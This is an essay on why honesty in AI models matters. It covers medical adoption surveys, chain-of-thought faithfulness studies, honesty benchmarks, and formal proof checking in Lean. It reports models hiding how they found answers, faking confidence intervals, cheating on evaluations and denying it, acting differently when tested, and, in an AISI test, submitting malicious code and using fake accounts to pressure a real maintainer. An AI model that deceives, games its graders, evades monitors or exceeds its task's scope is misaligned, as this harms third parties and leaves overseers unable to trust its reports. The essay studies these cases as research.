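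In medicine, the evidence is mainly what doctors say they need. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said it was important for adoption that a trusted organization validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. Teach and Shortliffe's survey did not offer this option. But majorities in the AMA's survey rated 19 of the 21 listed factors important, and most physicians already used AI without having all of these assurances.

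Insurance and liability are more specific obstacles. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was among the physicians' top requirements, and 31% ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI. A doctor who trusts a model may still not use it if an insurer won't cover its mistakes. Evidence of how often the model errs would help insurers set premiums but would not settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer has to pay.

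An employer's ban on chatbots is harder to interpret, because the employer may be worried about secrets rather than errors. When an AI tool came from outside their institution, 71% of physicians worried about patient privacy, compared with 42% when the institution provided it. A ban on ChatGPT would also be a poor defense against fabrication, because products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis, are involved in roughly a third of the American cases where Charlotin's database names the tool a lawyer used.

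Professionals have less control over how the public uses AI. Nearly half of physicians would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret X-rays and other scans (46%) or pathology results (49%), where patients can't easily notice a mistake. Yet 20% of American adults ask chatbots for medical advice, and 29% of physicians say that no patient has told them about using AI.

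## What dishonesty in advanced models would cost

A chatbot that invents a court case may have no internal sign that the case is false. If it does have some sign of doubt but doesn't include it in the answer, the lawyer using it has to check all twenty citations in a draft instead of just the two or three doubtful ones. Where a mistake can do more damage than a false citation, that extra checking may determine whether a model is worth using.

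### Accuracy, calibration, explanation and honesty

A model can be accurate, calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and able to explain its answers without being honest. It is honest if it does not state things it internally represents as false or hide information it has, including its uncertainty and what it has done.

A model that repeats an outdated drug dose it learned from old textbooks is honest but inaccurate. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave an accurate answer dishonestly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), describes how the model ran too broad a database query and saw an answer it was not supposed to have. It submitted that answer and hid how it had found it, stating a made-up, wider confidence interval so that the result would not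 look suspiciously precise. A test that scored only accuracy would not have detected this dishonesty.

Anthropic did not see this behavior in the final version. It noticed the episode partly by examining the model's internal activity, which included patterns its researchers associate with avoiding suspicion. Such evidence is useful because a dishonest model's statements don't reliably show what it knows.

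### Stated reasons are more output

MYCIN's rule traces recorded the computation itself, so any rule that affected the result had to appear in them. When a language model is asked for its reasons, it generates more text by the same process that produced the answer. That text may describe what happened inside the model, or it may only give a plausible reason why someone would answer that way.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this reasoning as it writes the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But much of the computation never appears as words, and *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) notes that the visible text can omit or distort what influenced the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its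 answer. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against stating reasons that played no part in their answer or leaving out reasons that did.

Researchers sometimes test faithfulness by altering a model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how they insert a mistake or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it.

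In another test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the answer the user seems to favor, and look for cases where the hint changes the model's choice. Faithful reasoning should then mention the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models. Among 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced, the share that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

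The newer figures are higher, but they cover mostly different models, and the rates depend heavily on how answers are scored. Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but their final answers did so only about 28.6% of the time. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know. Short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, but whatever the reason for the omission, someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

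Multiple-choice questions may make reasoning look less faithful than it is in harder work, because a model can often answer them without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But a model may be able to cheat without writing down a plan. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Anthropic described the final version as "greatly improved", though not completely free of reckless and deceptive behavior.

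### Measuring dishonesty

To show that a model has lied, rather than made a mistake, researchers need to know what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking each question in two settings. Neutral prompts established the model's normal answer. A second prompt gave it a reason to say something else, for example by making it a public-relations assistant for a company with something to hide. If the second answer contradicted the first, the model had lied, whether or not the first was correct. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, and many of the best models of the time lied often under pressure.

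MASK used instructions to pressure models to lie, so in some cases they may have been obeying whoever wrote the prompt, which is less worrying than a model deceiving its own user. A model that told the same lie with and without that pressure would pass the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested sometimes tried to break the rules of cybersecurity tests. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often the chain of thought did not mention the cheating either. Some models insisted that the action was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding, and AISI does not claim that all cheating involves an intent to deceive.

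More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Together with the MASK results, this suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability to make models honest, but also that capable models don't have to be dishonest.

### The July 2026 incident

The most serious recent case began as an AISI cybersecurity test in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of characters. AISI deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6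 Sol also took two such actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) found that no real harm resulted. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

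Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it had represented this as true, the fake accounts would have been more like a move in a game than a lie. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested for AISI whether it had. They took the summary of its work that the model had just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

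After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

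Once Mythos 5 had enough of this added information, a user who asked it about the maintainer would mostly have received correct answers, which is not quite lying, but still would not have known what it was about to do. Järviniemi and colleagues say the model's behavior is consistent with "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning towards whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. For example, Mythos 5 found a file with instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested. In many runs, models attacked without mentioning possible harm.

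The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training. In its system card, Anthropic had rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, so a buyer who relied on the card would have had little warning.

### The price of hidden doubt

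An example with invented figures shows how such behavior could make a capable tool worthless. Suppose a model's advice is right 95% of the time. Right advice is worth $100, and wrong advice costs $5,000. Checking an answer thoroughly enough to catch any error costs the user $120.

| What the user does | Average result per question |
|---|---|
| Uses every answer unchecked | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 95 − 250 = −$155 |
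| Checks every answer and uses the right ones | 95 − 120 = −$25 |
| Leaves the tool unused | $0 |
| Uses only the answers an honest model does not flag | 0.90 × 100 = $90 |

In the last row, the model flags a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and all its errors are among them. Half of the flagged answers are right, but checking one costs $120 for an even chance of gaining $100, so the user discards them all. The model is no more accurate than before, but it now earns the user an average of $90 per question, when previously it wasn't worth using.

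The gain depends on calibration as well as honesty, because a model cannot flag an error it has not detected. If the model fails to flag a share *h* of its errors, while still flagging the same number of right answers, the result becomes 90 − 250*h*, so the tool is worthless once *h* reaches 36%. The result is the same whether the model overlooked the errors or hid them.

It does make a difference to what the user can find out. Imagine a second model that also flags a tenth of its answers but chooses only right ones, and so hides every error. Of each 100 answers, the user would accept 85 right ones and five wrong ones, and lose 250 − 85 = $165 per question on average. From the flags alone, nobody could tell this model from the honest one. If the user thinks there is a probability *p* of having the dishonest model, the expected result is

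90(1 − *p*) − 165*p* = 90 − 255*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 35%. If a wrong answer cost $50,000, *p* would have to be below 3.6%. When mistakes are expensive enough, then, even a slight suspicion of dishonesty is a good reason not to use the tool.

The user could try to find out whether the model is honest by checking some of its unflagged answers. If it were dishonest, one in 18 of those answers would be wrong, so checking 53 would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The checks would cost $6,360, which the user would recover after 71 questions if the model were honest. This short audit would remove most of the doubt, provided the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

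That condition is the weak point. Järviniemi and colleagues observed no attacks by Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, but thought this might be partly because the model more often mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment might be being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects a test could pass any number of audits. An audit would also miss a model that conceals only very rare errors, because a limited number of tests is unlikely to reveal them. Test flights cannot certify a learning flight controller for the same reason.

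### Arguments about what honesty is worth

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made the first extended case for honest models in *Truthful AI* (2021). They distinguished honesty, where a system's statements match its beliefs, from truthfulness, where it avoids stating falsehoods. They argued for truthfulness as the public standard because outsiders can check a statement against the facts more easily than against a model's beliefs. A system would break this standard by stating "negligent falsehoods", which it should have been able to recognize as likely to be false. They thought that systems people could rely on to meet the standard would benefit the economy and public debate. They also warned that political interests could capture whatever body decided what counts as false.

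The illustration partly supports the choice of standard, since the user loses as much from a hidden error as from an overlooked one. But a standard that covers only statements could miss behavior like Mythos 5's in AISI's follow-up experiment. Given enough evidence, the model mostly answered direct questions correctly but still continued the attack. The standard would also work poorly on questions where outsiders can't establish the facts either.

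Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, is an especially important example. If AI systems could do most of it, safety research might keep pace with the growth of their capabilities. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separated empirical work, where experiments give researchers some way of judging the results, from conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system would behave, which is much harder to judge. A model trying to undermine the research could hold back its best ideas or make a flawed argument look convincing. Even a model with no such aim could produce work that merely appeals to the people grading it. Carlsmith was cautiously hopeful that success with empirical research would help people learn to evaluate and train models for conceptual work.

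If he is right about the difficulty, dishonesty would do the most harm where people most need help. AISI reached a similar view from its tests. It says cheating is especially dangerous in AI safety and security research because success there is hard to verify. AISI staff already read test transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated a model's results, which causes delays. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization.

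Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a smaller gain from honesty. They found that institutions mostly used old and simple models for high-stakes decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argued that organizations, laws and habits change slowly however capable models are, and that monitoring, fail-safes and other controls can limit the damage from a model nobody fully trusts. On this view, an honest model might be worth $90 per question only after a hospital had rebuilt its routines around it. Slow adoption until then would be partly sensible caution. The troubles of MYCIN and the Leeds program fit this argument well. But monitoring and other controls cost money, and an honest model would need fewer of them.

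### If competition forces people to use the models

One objection is that people would use dishonest models anyway. Language models spread despite their fabrications, and a company may feel it has to use a dishonest model if its rivals do. If so, dishonesty would lead to harm instead of disuse.

In the illustration, a user who bears only a share *s* of the cost of errors earns 95 − 250*s* dollars per question by using every answer unchecked. The user profits whenever *s* is below 38%, even though everyone together loses $155 per question. A lawyer whose client would bear most of the harm from a bad filing is in roughly this position. A company might also accept the loss if falling behind a competitor would cost it more.

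This objection changes the kind of loss and makes honesty more valuable. Replacing an unused dishonest model with an honest one gains $90 per question, while replacing a dishonest model whose answers people use without checking gains $90 + $155 = $245.

Which kind of loss is more likely depends on who can stop the tool from being used. Airlines compete fiercely, but none of them can fly passengers with a controller that a regulator has not approved. Chatbots need no comparable approval to reach most of their users. Competition also seems to be putting pressure on the people who build and test the models. AISI expects faster releases to leave outside evaluators less time to verify their results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring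 well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Proofs that need no honest author

A second objection is that nobody needs an honest author if they can check the work. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the AI-written proof on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps.

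One day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had reviewed it.
2. The code compiled without errors on the computers of dozens of people.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
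4. Several independent checking programs accepted every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the time each check took. The fastest program needed less than four minutes on a large computer. To check the proof, nobody had to read 17 million lines, understand the argument or trust the model that wrote it.

They did have to trust the checking programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unless instructed to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman still objects, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*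 (2026), that believing a result because Lean accepts it is "basically an appeal to authority". But Lean is a much safer authority than a model's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

A harder problem is making sure the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The attempt looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In other cases, a valid proof can establish something different from what readers suppose. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that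 it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Experts can read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. The classification of finite simple groups, which the AI company Axiom has proved in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. For a theorem like this, an honest account of what the definitions mean would still save experts a lot of work.

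The earlier invented figures show how far easy checking can replace honesty. The honest model is the same as before, but its user now also checks the flagged answers when that is worthwhile.

| Cost of checking an answer | Best result without honest flags | Best result with honest flags | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $94 (check everything) | $94.90 | $0.90 |
| $20 | $75 (check everything) | $93 | $18 |
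| $60 | $35 (check everything) | $90 | $55 |
| $120 | $0 (leave unused) | $90 | $90 |

The objection is therefore right about work like the Riemann proof, where checking takes so little effort that honesty adds almost nothing. But when checking would take more effort than correct advice is worth, the tool's entire value depends on its honesty.

### Work without a cheap check

Much valuable work is closer to the bottom of that table. A geologist could test PROSPECTOR's advice only by drilling, and a government that asks a model for a ten-year economic forecast has to wait ten years to see whether it was right. A doctor sees how a patient does on one treatment but not how they would have done on another, so even the outcome may not reveal bad advice. Somebody has to read all 50 papers to check that a summary of them has left out nothing important. Carlsmith's conceptual research may be the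 hardest to check, because experts can disagree for years about whether an argument is sound.

Some of this work could move up the table. Researchers can turn part of a problem into mathematics, test a forecasting model on questions that will have answers next month, or have several people check different parts of a long report. These methods make checking easier, but people still have to judge whether the part they can check is a good guide to the rest. For example, a model that forecasts next month's prices well and honestly may still be wrong about the next decade.

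Checking the result can also miss what a model did to get it. The Xena article describes compiling another huge AI-written Lean proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete all the user's files. The Lean community ran its final checks on a copy of the Riemann proof that could not execute any hidden instructions. In mathematics, these precautions are enough to separate a correct result from anything harmful that might come with it.

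Checking a model's answers is not enough when the model acts in the world. In AISI's cybersecurity test, a computer could check the answer perfectly, since a flag either matches or does not, but that check would not have revealed the fake accounts. Monitoring the model's reasoning might not have helped either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior in that incident, because the model's reasoning, though invalid, would have made its actions look justified.
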